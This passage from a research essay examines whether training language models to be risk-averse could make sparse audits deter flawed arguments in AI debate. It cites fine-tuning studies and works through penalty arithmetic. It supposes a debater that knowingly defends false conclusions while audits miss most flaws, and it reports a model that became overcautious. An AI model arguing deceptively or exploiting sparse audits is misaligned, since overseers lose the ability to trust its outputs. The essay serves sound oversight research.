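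These figures come from the July 2026 preprint. The conference abstract of *Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Risk Aversion in Language Models* gives somewhat lower figures of 65% for supervised fine-tuning and 46% for training on pairs. According to the abstract, the training did not significantly reduce scores on a general knowledge test, and the caution partly carried over to gambles over computing time, lives saved and money for a user.

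That is a large change from so little training, but a model that takes the dangerous gamble three times in ten is not safe, and Zhang and colleagues do not consider the result reliable enough for a failsafe. The questions are also hypothetical, and a model can learn to pick the risk-averse answer without acting on the same preference elsewhere. In one medium-stakes question, the model has $70,000 in the bank and must choose between two gambles. The first has an 86% chance of gaining $28,000 and a 14% chance of losing everything, while the second has a 78% chance of gaining $890,000 and a 22% chance of losing everything. At β = 0.01 the first is better, because losing $70,000 is so bad that only its probability matters.

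Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues (*Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents*, 2026) tested for this weakness. They rewrote the benchmark by, for example, placing the choice inside a larger task, requiring the model to act through a software tool, or replacing the numbers with words such as "likely". Two Qwen models trained with the methods from Zhang and colleagues made the right choice only 46% to 57% of the time on these versions. When there was no list of options, the trained models often fell back on the answer format they had learned and put the whole budget into the gamble.

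As an alternative, Dhoot and colleagues described a risk-averse character in plain language, let a copy of the model read the description, and trained the model to behave like that copy without seeing the description. They left the benchmark's usual format out of training. On the rewritten versions, their best Qwen models made the right choice 90% and 95% of the time. The older methods did as well or better on two Gemma models, so neither approach is clearly better. The larger Gemma model also became too cautious, refusing every favourable gamble in a test of how precisely it had learned the intended degree of risk aversion.

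All four models also came to prefer immediate rewards more strongly. This would be an unwelcome side effect in a debater, because the audit comes after the verdict, and a later penalty is less of a deterrent to a model that puts most weight on the next reward.

### Deterrence where no audit was ever sampled

A risk-averse disposition could in principle deter flawed arguments even if auditors never catch one. Suppose a developer tells the debater that auditors check 1% of debates and what happens if they find a flaw. A model that understands this, believes it and dislikes the gamble can write a sound argument the first time. The square-root limit on learning from catches would not apply, because the model gets this information from the prompt instead of from sampled penalties.

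Risk aversion can deter a debater from making a flawed argument only if the debater knows the argument is flawed. A debater that sets out to defend a conclusion it believes to be false will often know this, even if it can't point to the wrong step. One that has merely drifted toward persuasive arguments may not know.

The model would also have to care about the penalty, and it may not care about a number in a training script. For this reason Forethought prefers real resources to "points". An AI can use resources for almost any goal, but it might be cautious about points and still be reckless about everything else.

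If a score is enough to motivate the debater, a larger penalty can again replace risk aversion. The developer can tell a risk-neutral debater that the penalty is 19 instead of 5, and it will then have no reason to prefer a flawed argument. With real payments, larger penalties are expensive because the debater cannot lose more than it has, so the developer must give it more money to lose. Suppose a flawed argument would earn the debater an extra $20, but it would lose everything if caught. At an audit rate of 1%, a risk-neutral debater needs at least $1,980 at stake before it prefers the sound argument. With exponential utility at β = 0.01, about $294 is enough. Risk aversion is therefore useful here for the same reason it was useful to Becker's government, which also faced a limit on fines.

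Further training could erode the model's risk aversion. With a penalty of 5 in the running example, ordinary training still favours flawed arguments, whatever the model's attitude to risk. A penalty of 19 would remove this pressure, but it would also deter flawed arguments even if the model were not risk-averse.

A strong enough risk-averse disposition might survive training, since training cannot reinforce arguments that the debater never writes. A run as long as those of Wang and colleagues includes about 307,000 answers. If a debater wrote a flawed argument once in 100,000 answers, such a run would contain about three, probably too few to change the debater's behaviour. If it wrote one in 30% of its answers, the run would contain more than 90,000, and a 1% audit would miss about 99% of them. The models that Zhang and colleagues trained are much closer to the second case, since they still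 chose the gamble about 30% of the time at the highest stakes.
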